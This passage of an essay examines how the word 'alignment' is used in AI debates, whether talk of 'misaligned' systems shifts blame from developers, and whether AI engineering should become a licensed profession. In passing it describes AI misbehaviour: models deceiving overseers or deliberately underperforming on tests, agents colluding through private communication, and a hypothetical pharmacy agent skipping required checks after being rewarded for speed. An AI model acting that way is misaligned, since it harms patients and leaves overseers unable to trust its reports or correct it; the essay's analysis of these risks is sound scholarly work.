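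Grietzer and Jha's main example of a hidden theory is the Berkeley Model, which they name after work in the late 2010s at the research centre Russell founded at Berkeley. According to this model, an advanced AI agent either has a human utility function or wants to take over. Teaching machines what people value would then be nearly enough both to prevent a takeover and to secure a good future.

On this model, engineers can work out how to give a machine values and leave the choice of values to others. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis" and doubts it too. He points out that reinforcement learning, a common training method, teaches a system to maximise a reward over time. That makes it a better fit for a moral theory in which people should maximise happiness than for one in which individuals have rights that no amount of happiness can override. If so, the choice of training method already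 favours some values over others.

Grietzer and Jha also doubt that learning values is the main difficulty. People can be considerate to their friends without knowing everything they care about, and a machine could understand human values perfectly without caring about them. Finally, they think the model neglects the companies and markets around the machine. The institute's late founder, Peter Eckersley, worried that competition would favour powerful profit-maximising systems at the public's expense.

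One reader replied that the essay sounded like the work of someone who had misunderstood the Berkeley Model and was attacking a caricature. This criticism has some merit. Grietzer and Jha themselves say that the model's assumptions no longer dominate technical research, and those assumptions fit badly with MIRI's 2014 agenda, which has only a short chapter on value learning.

Another reader defended the broad label by comparing it with "ethics". Someone who studies ethics may be working out how to allocate donor organs or asking whether moral claims can be true. Nobody proposes to abolish the word because it covers both, and it still describes their work more specifically than "philosophy" would. A third reader preferred to add qualifiers when needed and leave other people's vocabulary alone.

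The comparison with ethics is a good defence of "alignment" as the name of a field, but a weaker defence of "aligned" as a description of a product, because progress on one meaning can be a setback on another. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński focus on three meanings: reliable performance, good effects on society, and avoiding takeover. Training a model to make up fewer facts should improve its performance and reduce misinformation. But if the model also comes to understand its own situation better, it may become more capable of deceiving its overseers or deliberately doing badly on a test.

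They concede that some measures avoid such conflicts. Filtering the training data, for example, may help both to prevent a takeover and to improve AI's effects on society, with little loss of performance. Nobody knows how often the purposes conflict, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński list this as a question for future experiments. The word's different meanings could still mislead a regulator. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", but its provisions on auditing don't distinguish between the meanings. An official worried about racial bias might therefore get an audit of whether a model can copy itself.

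### Why the word is easy to agree with

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues that people can agree on alignment because the word is so vague. The paper borrows the term "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. An empty signifier has no fixed meaning, so groups that want different things can rally behind it, much as voters with opposite complaints can all support "change". Few people object to AI that is "aligned with human values" as long as nobody says which values. Kirk and colleagues found researchers proposing to align models with people's standards, wants, motives, expectations and goals, among other things.

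This agreement becomes harder to maintain when a developer hires people to rate a model's answers. The developer has to choose which qualities they should rate, and whether to define those qualities or let the raters define them. Kirk and colleagues say that choosing which values to use then becomes a matter of choosing whose values to use.

Developers differ widely in how much they tell raters about what to look for. Researchers at Google gave raters a detailed definition of safety drawn from the company's AI principles. Researchers at Anthropic asked for helpful and harmless answers but mostly let raters interpret those words for themselves. Another group asked raters how far an edited answer improved on the original "in terms of alignment with human values", and left them to work out what that meant.

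Kirk and colleagues say that developers should state which approach they have chosen, but don't say that one approach is right. Not every quality needs a definition. They quote a Polish dictionary of 1745 whose entry for "horse" says that everyone can see what a horse is. The length of an answer is just as obvious, but its harmlessness needs to be defined.

The examples show that "alignment" covers many practices, but they don't test whether vagueness made the word popular. LaCroix and colleagues also distinguish their complaint from the claim that "alignment" is an empty signifier, a term with no settled meaning. They think it has several plausible meanings that speakers can use with different audiences. Their description seems to fit research papers better, since researchers have to choose some measure before they can train a model, but "empty" is a fair description of many mission statements.

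### Calling a system aligned and showing that it is

Krueger argues that the common confusions about alignment all make the situation look better than it is. The most important confusion is between being aligned and having been shown to be aligned, which he calls the assurance problem. When a company says its model is aligned, he writes, it means the model seems aligned to the company's own staff. Developers train a model by trial and error, which Krueger compares to teaching a dog tricks with treats, rather than writing its goals line by line, and afterwards they find it hard to tell what goals it has learned.

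The pharmacy's supplier, with its 500 successful tests, is in the same position. Großmann cites mathematical results suggesting that no general procedure can certify that a complex system will meet its target in every situation it might encounter. But these results concern the worst case, and a pharmacy can still enforce a narrow rule, for instance with ordinary software that blocks any approval without a recorded check.

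Krueger also objects to treating "aligned" as a yes-or-no matter. No AI system has ever been perfectly aligned, so the useful question is "how aligned is aligned enough?", and he says nobody knows the answer. The word also leads people to assume that methods which work on today's chatbots will work on much more capable systems. Those systems might deceive their testers, or be designed by other AI systems in ways no person understands.

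Even a complete technical solution would leave open whose intentions the machines should serve. Krueger fears they might serve companies that care mainly about profit, or a small group that wants to seize power. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also thinks it is a mistake to focus on machines escaping control. In his view the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including an easier way to create dangerous technologies. He argues that much alignment work, though well intended, brings that danger closer.

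Krueger is right about the confusions on his list, but they mostly come from careless use of "aligned". Careless use of "misaligned" can make a system sound more dangerous than it is. One forum participant remarked that an image generator that draws a hand with the wrong number of fingers is misaligned, in the sense that it doesn't do what its user wants. That description might needlessly alarm someone who knows the word from debates about human extinction. A campaigner could use this ambiguity to frighten a company's customers, just as the company could use it to reassure them.

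### Judging alignment by what happened

Großmann argues against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes alone. He imagines an AI system inventing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system's developers could reasonably have called it aligned. If Transformers caused severe harm decades later, anyone judging the system only by its consequences would have to relabel it as misaligned, and would have no obvious date at which to stop counting consequences.

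The developers' intentions alone don't settle whether a system is aligned. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word "intention" can refer to an instruction, a broader goal, an expected result or a result the person would have approved of. After an accident, people can therefore nearly always find a sense of the word in which the system violated the developers' intentions.

Courts face the same temptation in negligence cases, because a danger often looks obvious once it has hurt someone. They are supposed to judge conduct without hindsight, and Großmann wants alignment judged the same way. By this standard, the last row of the pharmacy table is weak. A hospital admission cannot show that the agent was misaligned, since the pharmacy's records might have omitted the antibiotic, but it is a good reason to read the log of skipped checks, which can.

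The comparison is limited because alignment has no default standard. The law requires reasonable care in general, so a court can find a pharmacy negligent for an omission that nobody had thought to forbid. A system can be misaligned only if someone chose a target for it in advance.

Choosing the target in advance also has drawbacks, as Großmann admits. In another of his examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind. The work looks harmless, but it becomes dangerous when a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction. People's values also change, and AI systems may contribute to that. If people who use AI agents every day become more comfortable with machines making decisions, the agents will have changed the standard people judge them by.

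One reply is that developers could align AI with principles chosen through a fair process, which could be repeated as values change. Großmann finds this more plausible than a fixed list of values, but objects that somebody must then define a fair process. This is true, but countries hold elections even though people disagree about what makes an election fair.

### Aligned parts in a harmful whole

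Großmann's other main argument is that alignment "does not compose", meaning that systems that are each aligned need not be aligned as a group. Suppose pharmacists hear a rumour that an antibiotic is running out. Each pharmacy's ordering agent buys an extra month's supply, exactly as its manager wants, and together the agents empty the wholesaler's shelves and cause a shortage.

A single system can cause a similar problem by changing the world it learns from. Großmann cites Ensign and colleagues' 2018 study of predictive policing. When a program sends more officers to a neighbourhood, they observe more crime there, so the program sends still more officers. This can keep escalating even if the officers record crime accurately wherever they go.

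Experiments on groups of AI agents provide some support. Shen and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with simulated organisations of several agents, all using models trained on the written principles that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. The organisations met business goals more effectively but did worse on ethics. Nakamura and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared, cooperative goal and found that private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, although agents that discussed colluding did not always do so.

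Großmann acknowledges that such studies define alignment differently and that none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned at the start. The groups might therefore have magnified small existing flaws. The antibiotic example makes the logical point without relying on the experiments, but it doesn't show how often such things happen.

Großmann argues that in a complex society nobody can reliably say in advance which small changes will grow into catastrophes. This is his reply to anyone who might defend alignment as only ever meant to prevent catastrophes. He still calls alignment research an important form of risk control. He objects to people who expect a final solution, and quotes MIRI's demand that AI development stop until "the alignment problem has been solved". He fears that waiting for such a solution could delay measures that institutions need now.

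### Would another name work better?

Several people have proposed replacements, including "AI existential safety", which names what is at stake. Krueger notes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that the older phrase "long-term safety" has the fault of suggesting that the danger is far away, which "existential safety" doesn't do. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) gives a further reason to prefer the term. Even if engineers made every self-driving car safe, humanity could still go extinct through the combined side effects of many AI systems. "Existential safety" covers that possibility, whereas "alignment" suggests that a particular system went wrong.

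But the phrase names a result, which might depend on treaties as much as on training methods, so researchers would still need a name for the technical work. It also keeps the word "safety". *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* complains that people take the word to mean that a useless but harmless machine would be a success, or that nobody may ever take a risk. And the phrase is of little use to the pharmacy, whose agent could injure patients every week without threatening humanity's survival.

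*"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, a forum essay, proposes two new words. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI system to do what its owner intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" would mean choosing good goals for it. In Twitter polls the author had run, people split fairly evenly between these two meanings of "alignment". The author suspected that when people hear "aligned" they "just hear 'Good'".

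"Aimability" avoids that problem, since a weapon can be highly aimable. It also makes it clearer that somebody has to choose the goal. But pairing it with "goalcraft" implies that the two jobs are separate, which is the part of the simple thesis that Gabriel doubts. If a training method makes some goals easier to instil than others, the people doing the aiming are already doing some of the goalcraft.

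Yudkowsky's older term, "friendliness", at least means that the machine should be good for people. But the word's everyday meaning confused outsiders from the start, and chatbots have made this worse, because a chatbot that flatters its users is friendly in the ordinary sense, whatever its effect on humanity.

Some people who worry about extinction now use the deliberately clumsy term "AI notkilleveryoneism". Its main advantage is that companies are unlikely to use it to advertise a polite chatbot. In March 2023 MIRI published a post about a kind of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The parenthesis suggests that readers still needed the old word to understand the new one. One critic feared that the term would make journalists take the worry less seriously. Another thought people should avoid it unless they were confident that misaligned AI would kill literally everyone, since one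 can fear a takeover without believing that.

The established alternatives are ambiguous too. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that "control" can mean the general problem of steering AI or a specific set of guardrails, and that "AI security" can mean computer security or national security. It ranks a standard set of definitions ninth among its priorities by cost-effectiveness.

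Jha, Svarc and Bagiński would keep the word "alignment" but add a qualifier. For example, an experiment on whether a current model has desirable preferences could be described as a study of "preference alignment". Critics could then dispute whether the model has preferences without rejecting the worry about takeover that led to the experiment.

This is the most practical of the proposals, because a speaker can adopt it without waiting for anyone else. The pharmacy's manager could avoid the word "aligned" and say that, according to the log, the agent ran the required check in 99.8 percent of last year's approvals. But people drop qualifiers. MIRI dropped "value" from "value alignment" on purpose, and Krueger finds that many researchers who call a model "pretty aligned" are talking only about intent alignment.

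## Does the word shift responsibility from people to machines?

Critics who say that "alignment" shifts responsibility from people to machines need four separate claims:

1. People call the AI system "misaligned", and seldom its makers.
2. A sentence with the system as its subject makes the system look like the source of the wrong.
3. Attention to the system leaves less for the people who designed, tested and released it.
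4. Developers benefit from this.

Most critics focus on one or two of these claims and assume the rest. The claim about developers could be true even if the others were false, since a company can benefit from a word that misleads nobody.

The word "responsible" adds to the confusion because it can mean either causing something or having to answer for it. A burst pipe is responsible for a flood in the first sense, and the plumber who fitted it badly is responsible in the second. Naming the pipe as the cause doesn't clear the plumber, and usually leads people to him. The critics therefore have to show that talk of misalignment changes who has to answer, and not just what people name as the cause.

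### What people call misaligned

Researchers mostly apply the word to models. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* describes a field that attributes harms as different as toxic speech and unauthorised actions by AI agents to models being "misaligned" with human values. The paper is based on a close reading of 94 studies, but the reading was meant to find out how researchers think about values, so it doesn't count what they call misaligned.

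At least one important exception comes from OpenAI's researchers, who explained in 2022 why models like GPT-3 make up facts, produce toxic text or ignore instructions. They called the training objective itself "misaligned", because developers had trained the models to predict the next word on a webpage rather than to do what a user asks without causing harm. Somebody chose that objective, so here the word refers to a human decision. *Desired behaviors* (Schwerzmann and Campolo, 2025) quotes the passage at length. But when the passage lists the faults, its grammatical subject is the models, and it calls their behaviour "unintended", which implies that the developers meant well.

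The word can also describe people and institutions. Shapiro and Shachter borrowed from an economists' problem about employers and employees with different interests. *The Artificiality of Alignment* suggests that alignment research is itself "misaligned", because it is poorly equipped for the widespread, concrete suffering that AI might cause. People can also call a company misaligned with the public and be understood. The critics have identified a strong habit of speech, but the language doesn't require it.

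### Whether the machine looks like the wrongdoer

In a 2026 preprint, Edervaldo José de Souza Melo argues that writing about alignment can shift responsibility from people to machines. Such writing often credits systems with values, intentions or goals, which are normally signs of a moral agent, a being that can do right or wrong and be held responsible for it. In "some cases", Melo says, writers go on to treat the system as the main bearer of obligations, and so lose sight of the people and institutions that designed, deployed and used it. Melo calls the paper's central claim modest.

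A 2026 essay on the website AIhub says more bluntly that mistaking functional independence for moral agency creates "a linguistic mechanism for deflecting responsibility". A thermostat has a little functional independence, since it turns on the heating by itself, but nobody thinks it can be guilty of anything. An AI agent that books travel or approves prescriptions has much more independence, and people might be tempted to treat it as guilty when it makes a mistake.

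Schwerzmann and Campolo give the example "a model ought to provide truthful responses", which, taken literally, gives the model a duty. This wording does no harm when everyone knows who will have to pay if the duty isn't met. For example, a notice may say that dogs must not foul the pavement, but dog owners know that it applies to them, because the council fines owners.

"The bridge failed" works in the same way. The sentence doesn't excuse the engineer, and an inquiry into her work often begins with it. Campaigners have used "the algorithm is biased" for years to hold AI companies to account. In law, "the product was defective" is the first step towards making the manufacturer pay. Making the machine the subject of a sentence is therefore not enough to excuse its makers.

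The comparison with bridges has two weaknesses. First, people don't think a bridge wants to fall, but a chatbot says "I", gives reasons for what it did and apologises when a user complains. Readers who already half believe there is someone inside the machine may well take "misaligned" as a judgment of its character, especially if they know the word from Dungeons & Dragons. Second, when a bridge fails, investigators can usually find out which engineer approved the design. Many people contribute to a language model, and often none of them has approved it the way an engineer approves a bridge. People are therefore less used to looking for a person behind an AI failure, so the wording may matter more. Experiments on blame could test whether it does.

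Defenders can also point out that "aligned" implies someone who does the aligning. Schwerzmann and Campolo cite the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines alignment partly as the action of "bringing into line", and things don't usually bring themselves into line. This is a good defence of "aligned", but it works less well for "misaligned". A car's wheels can go out of alignment when the driver hits a pothole, and crooked teeth may have grown that way. A developer can therefore take credit for a model's good behaviour by saying "we aligned the model", and describe its bad behaviour without accepting blame by saying "the model was misaligned". The remedy is to ask, whenever a system turns out to be misaligned, who was supposed to align it.

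### Behaviour that nobody specified

Engineers also need a word for unintended behaviour in trained systems. A programmer who writes "skip the check when the queue is long" has specified the behaviour, and her colleagues can find the line. Developers of a language model can't specify truthfulness this way. As Schwerzmann and Campolo explain, developers can only encourage it through examples, so the model may also learn something nobody asked for. "Bug" suggests a faulty line of code, and there may not be one. "Misalignment" at least indicates that the behaviour departs from what the developers intended.

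*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* disputes the suggestion that such behaviour is surprising. Drawing on work by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, it argues that accidents are by-products of basic design choices, including choices about data, computing power and how developers deliver a model to customers. It also cites Olivia Guest's view that designers know the structure of their models because they built them, and that claiming not to know how the models work is a form of mysticism.

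Guest's point goes too far, because a developer can know every number in a model and still be unable to predict its answer to a new question. But the argument about design choices is sound, because people can foresee behaviour that nobody specified. Suppose the pharmacy's supplier trained its agent by rewarding short waits. Nobody told the agent to skip checks, but any experienced pharmacist could have warned the supplier that rewarding speed would have that effect. Even if the supplier had no idea what the agent would do, selling it was still the supplier's choice.

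A word for the gap between target and behaviour is therefore useful, as long as nobody infers from it whether the gap was foreseeable. The 2022 OpenAI passage comes close to using the word properly, because it describes what the models do wrong and then traces the fault to an objective that developers had chosen.

### Where the attention goes

The best-known charge of evasion comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who criticise the race to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a hypothetical system that would match or surpass people at most tasks. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, describes their 2024 paper on a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. According to the page, the movement to build AGI produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, "while using the language of 'safety' and 'benefiting humanity'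 to evade accountability".

That summary doesn't mention "alignment". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* cites Gebru and Torres in support of its own related claim that value alignment's technical focus and the picture of misaligned AI as a danger to human survival both help developers evade accountability. This is a reasonable extension of their argument, but their own claim is about different words, so citing them as having shown what the word "alignment" does would be inaccurate.

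Their paper does suggest how developers could evade responsibility. In its abstract, as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. No one can show that a system failed if its purpose was never stated. The word "alignment" may help the critics here, because a developer who calls a system aligned can be asked what it is aligned with, and a definite answer would supply the standard that talk of AGI leaves out.

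Gebru and Torres also trace the enthusiasm for AGI to a group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, which they call TESCREAL and connect to twentieth-century eugenics. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. That dispute is about where the ideas came from, so the charge of evasion could be true whichever side is right.

In The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, complains instead that people in the industry "position accountability right out into the future", generally by talking about AGI. She was also suspicious of the licences that many speakers at the hearing had proposed, because companies might tick the boxes and carry on as before, without facing "any real liability when these systems go wrong". West is worried about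 delay, and a company could postpone accountability while accepting that its own staff, not a machine, will one day have to answer.

The quarrel over the open letter of March 2023 was likewise mainly about which harms deserve attention, and both sides made demands of companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and collected over 30,000 signatures. Critics replied that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

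The letter is also evidence that people who talk about alignment can hold developers responsible. Stuart Russell, who popularised "value alignment", signed it, and it called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause voluntarily. An accompanying policy brief recommended more public money for alignment research and making developers liable for harm. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, called alignment the most important problem humanity would ever have to solve, and he evidently also wanted to constrain the companies.

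Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that the stereotype of two hostile camps, which they call Ethics and Alignment, is mostly false. People in both camps think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same proposals for regulation. But Bristow and colleagues find a real difference over how much control developers have. People in the Ethics camp believe developers can do something about the effects of their technology and should answer for them. People in the Alignment camp are more sceptical about developers' control, and tend to see the future as partly determined by geopolitics and economic competition.

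That difference may matter more than the vocabulary. If a laboratory's managers believe a rival will build a dangerous system if they don't, they already have an excuse that doesn't depend on calling the system misaligned.

Replacing the word "alignment" with "ethics" might not help much either. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, accuses people who talk about "AI ethics" of a similar evasion. She thinks institutions should refuse to use automated statistics to make certain decisions about people. Instead, she says, they treat the matter as one of algorithmic fairness and value alignment, as though the only problem were individual biases that engineers could correct. If Tafani is right, a company could replace its alignment team with an ethics team and still avoid asking whether it should automate these decisions at all.

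The word may still distract some people. A researcher can sign a letter in a minute and then spend decades studying models, which may leave little time for institutions. But to show that the word has this effect, critics need to compare what people who use it pay attention to with what they would otherwise have paid attention to, and nobody quoted here has done that.

### What developers gain

Developers benefit from calling their products aligned. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reports that the European Parliament uses Anthropic's language models to provide access to its archives, and that it chose them because Anthropic claimed that its training method produces value-aligned systems. According to the paper, no one had independently evaluated the method, but governments had accepted the claim as a sign that the models complied with the law.

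This benefit comes from using "aligned" as praise. The critics' argument is about "misaligned", and it depends on developers benefiting when that word is used to explain a failure, which is less obvious. If the pharmacy's supplier says that its agent was misaligned, it admits that its product did not do what it was supposed to do. A supplier that wanted to avoid blame would do better to say that the pharmacy had misused the agent. That sentence has people as its subject, and it moves the blame much further from the supplier than "misaligned" does.

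A company might still prefer saying "misaligned" to admitting that it didn't test enough. The word sounds like the name of a deep scientific problem that even the best researchers have yet to solve, and few people expect a company to have solved it before releasing a product. This is probably how the word helps a developer most. But it helps only if the listener confuses the hard general problem of guaranteeing that a much more intelligent machine will share human values with the easy, particular one of testing an agent on a busy afternoon, which the supplier could have done.

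### A softer word for harm

Bristow and colleagues separately argue that "misalignment" can be a euphemism. Their example is a biased automated decision that affects someone's job prospects, credit score or criminal record. They write that calling this "a mere 'misalignment'" avoids more confronting terms. A euphemism makes the harm sound smaller, whoever caused it. "Our staff misaligned the system" attributes the problem to people, but it would still be a euphemism if thousands of women had lost job interviews as a result.

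They also object that the word suggests two well-defined things that somebody has to line up. This picture leaves out difficult trade-offs between people who want incompatible things, and the mathematical obstacles to combining many people's preferences into a single collective one. For example, a bank that can't satisfy two definitions of fairness at once, and has to choose between them, will wrong somebody by one definition or the other whatever adjustments it makes.

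In some cases "misaligned" is false as well as mild. Suppose an employer asks for a tool that picks applicants who resemble its past recruits, nearly all of whom were men, and the tool rejects women. The tool has done what the employer asked, but calling it misaligned implies that the employer had a better aim, which the tool failed to meet. An investigator shouldn't give whoever set the target that benefit of the doubt before finding out what the target was.

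"Misaligned" isn't always a euphemism. When researchers who worry about human extinction call a system misaligned, they may mean that it could kill everybody. The word is a euphemism when the speaker knows a plainer one that fits the facts, such as "discriminated" or "lied". An engineer who has found that a model behaves strangely, but doesn't yet know whether anyone was hurt, has no plainer word to use.

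Bristow and colleagues criticize the rival terms just as severely. They argue that "ethics" is misleading because people who worry about the distant future are also doing ethics. Using "safety" only for the risk of extinction implies that a biased police system doesn't threaten the safety of the people it affects. "Long term" flatters its users by implying that they are farsighted. They still use the capitalized "Ethics" and "Alignment" as shorthand for the two stereotypes.

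### Who chooses the values

Even if everyone agrees that developers must answer for what their systems do, somebody has to decide which values a system should follow. At present companies largely do, and some people think they decide too much. This complaint is in tension with the charge of evasion, because a rule that made developers answer for everything their models said would give them reason to decide even more.

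Schwerzmann and Campolo develop the worry most fully. They reject both the view that alignment is a technical necessity and the view that it is pure ideology meant to hide what companies do. They distinguish four senses of the word. The first is the technical sense familiar from machine translation. The second concerns how well the output of a newly trained model meets people's expectations. Such a model reproduces patterns in its data. Schwerzmann and Campolo call this "is" normativity because the patterns already reflect the norms of the societies that produced the data. The third concerns further training to bring in values that developers have chosen, which they call "ought" normativity. The fourth belongs to philosophical debates about human extinction.

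Schwerzmann and Campolo think these senses share a concern with control. Developers can't specify everything a model will do in advance, so they try to steer it away from behaviour they don't want. Hardly anyone objects to a model that is truthful, helpful and harmless, but these values come with many unstated ones. A chatbot that presents knowledge in neutral bullet points teaches its users what an answer should look like, and an image generator may treat white faces and conventional families as normal. Schwerzmann and Campolo think companies stand to profit if such norms become standard around the world.

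Schwerzmann and Campolo conclude that an ethics of control weakens people's capacity to make moral judgments and political decisions about how to live with AI. In the pharmacy, a manager who asks how to align the agent has already accepted that an agent will approve prescriptions, which the staff and patients might have wanted to discuss first. They add that people also adapt to machines by adopting values that developers can encode. A pharmacy might come to judge its service by waiting times because the agent can measure them, and stop asking whether anyone talked to the patient.

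One reply is that a model whose developer declined to choose any values would still reproduce the norms in its training data, which nobody voted for either. Schwerzmann and Campolo's own account of "is" normativity implies this. The word "alignment" also doesn't prevent a public decision about values. Gabriel uses it constantly, and he is looking for principles that people who disagree could accept as fair.

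But practice is far from Gabriel's proposal. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* found that most of the 94 studies it examined use preferences as a stand-in for values, which can reduce a complicated cultural matter to a choice between two answers. Researchers are also replacing the people who rate those answers with other AI models. Human raters can at least object to their instructions, even if their employers ignore them, and the paper warns that replacing them could close off ways for people to contest a model's values.

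Pope Leo XIV places AI in an older argument about who holds power over whom. His encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, a teaching document for the whole Catholic Church, is subtitled "On the safeguarding of the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". According to The Pillar's reader's guide, *‘Magnifica humanitas’* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum*, and had chosen his papal name mainly because that encyclical addressed "the social question" of the first industrial revolution. He has said that AI brings "new challenges for the defense of human dignity, justice, and labor". *Rerum novarum* dealt with what employers, workers and the state owe one another, not with whether the factory machines had the right goals. The same approach to the pharmacy would start with what the agent does to the pharmacist's work and who decided to install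 it, questions that would remain open even if the agent were perfectly aligned.

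## The language of professional ethics

Professional ethics, like *Rerum novarum*, is about what people owe one another. A profession usually differs from other skilled work in four ways. Its members have expert knowledge that their clients can't easily check. They have a duty to the public that can override their employer's orders. They must meet a standard of competence, and a body of their peers can discipline them or bar them from practising.

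Writers on AI apply the language of professional ethics to the people who build a system, the people who use it and, more recently, the system itself. This language fits a pharmacist very well, an AI developer less well and a model least well.

### Codes and licences

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, begins with the duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Engineers must also be "faithful agents" of their employers, and the code specifies what they must do when the two duties conflict. If an employer overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer "and such other authority as may be appropriate". If the employer insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.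 NSPE reviewed engineering societies' codes and found that all but a few address disclosing concerns to authorities.

The counterpart in computing is the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). ACM asks its members to ensure that "the public good is the central concern" in all professional computing work, and treats violations as "inconsistent with membership". But it hears complaints only about members, and nobody needs to be a member to write software, so a programmer it expelled could keep working.

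Hardly any software developer needs a licence either. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the American licensing exams, introduced one in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it. Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* says that American judges have almost universally declined to hold software engineers to the professional standards of doctors and lawyers. AI developers are in the same position. They have expert knowledge, which is the first mark of a profession, and a published version of the second, but nothing that could exclude them from the work.

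The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows why the duty to go outside the firm matters. The company's software detected when regulators were testing a diesel car and reduced its pollution during the test. Software engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities, according to *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). Researchers have attributed an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States to the excess pollution.

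### Choi's test for a profession

In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, asks when the law should treat an occupation as a profession. He thinks licences and codes are the wrong criteria. The question matters because courts hold professionals to a different standard. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. In a malpractice case, it decides only whether the defendant departed from the customary practices of her field, as other practitioners describe them, and it may not find the custom itself unreasonable.

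Choi would reserve this treatment for work that meets three conditions. Practitioners have to rely on their own judgment because the science is inexact, bad outcomes happen even when practitioners are competent, and society can't do without the service. Some patients die no matter how good their doctor is, and jurors who saw only the death would be too quick to blame her. The doctrine doesn't depend on a profession's prestige, since courts developed it when medicine and law were divided among themselves and not much respected.

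Choi then looks at what AI developers do. They choose a learning algorithm and its initial settings, largely by trial and error, then gather data, start the training and test the result. The system configures itself during training, so developers exercise their discretion mostly at a few points, and Choi expects experts to agree on more of those choices in time. Bad outcomes are certain, but in 2024 he didn't think AI was essential in the way that medicine is. He compared it to early air travel, whose promise was obvious but whose operators had to pay for every crash.

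Choi recommends strict liability for now, meaning that the developer pays whether or not anyone was careless. He thinks courts should later judge developers by reasonable care where experts agree on what that is, and by professional custom where they don't. He doesn't ask for licences.

The professional standard might not be good for patients. If every supplier of pharmacy agents tested them without a queue, each would be following the custom of its field, and a jury could not object that the custom was foolish. Choi is aware of such dangers, and he also wonders whether an occupation should govern itself when many of its leading members say that self-governance can't work.

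The weakest part of his case today is the claim that AI isn't essential, which depends on how people live rather than on the technology. His test is whether people would suffer acute hardship without the service. If a pharmacy has dismissed the staff who used to handle repeat prescriptions, its AI service might meet that test within a year, which would strengthen the supplier's claim to more lenient treatment.

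Choi also supports the critics of alignment on one point, complaining in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that popular approaches to AI safety study the technology while "averting attention from the workers behind the curtain". His main example, though, is the European Union's AI Act, and in *AI Malpractice* he makes the same complaint about lawyers who ask whether an AI product has a defect. If he is right, replacing "misaligned" with "defective" would still keep attention on the machine.

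His classification of harms also shows that "misalignment" covers only a small part of the subject. He distinguishes accidents, intended harms and foreseeable misuse, and within each he separates systems that get something wrong from systems that faithfully reproduce an existing pattern. Failures of alignment are mainly accidents in which a system gets something wrong, such as a self-driving car's collision. A program designed to make fake pornography does what its developer wanted, as does one designed to profile people by race. A critic using the language of professional ethics can condemn both developers without first finding anything wrong with their programs.

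### Sharma's oath

Chinmayi Sharma, also a law professor, wants to make AI engineering the profession that Choi thinks it isn't yet. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) blames harmful AI on engineers who lack the skill to make better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. She would require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to complete standardised training and demonstrate competence to get the licence, and follow binding technical and ethical standards to keep it. Tribunals of other professionals would hear complaints from the public and from colleagues, and could end an engineer's career.

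Sharma's opening example is the rush to build medical AI in 2020. Developers produced hundreds of tools for diagnosing COVID-19 and predicting its spread, some of them within four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for use on patients, although hospitals were already using some. Sharma thinks engineers would have hesitated to sell such tools if doing so had been malpractice. She also expects licensing to help engineers resist their employers, since they could refuse an order to build faster by saying they might lose their licences if they obeyed.

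Choi doubts that a field so young, with so little agreement on standards, is ready for a professional standard of care. Sharma replies that youth and disagreement are reasons to professionalise. Her reply is convincing for the COVID tools, because an exam at the time could have tested for the mistakes their developers made. It is less convincing for the most advanced models, because the examiners may not know the right answers themselves.

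Professions also use their rules to protect their own incomes, a danger Sharma acknowledges. NSPE's code used to forbid engineers to bid against one another on price. The society defended the ban as a safety measure, arguing that cheap engineering is dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. The code still carries a notice about the former rule.

### Whether a code changes what people do

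Sharma hopes that a profession would turn individual good intentions into a shared culture. McNamara and colleagues tested a small part of that hope by studying whether seeing the ACM code changes the decisions developers say they would make. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals, most of them over 40 and all with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined being the new lead developer at a company. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

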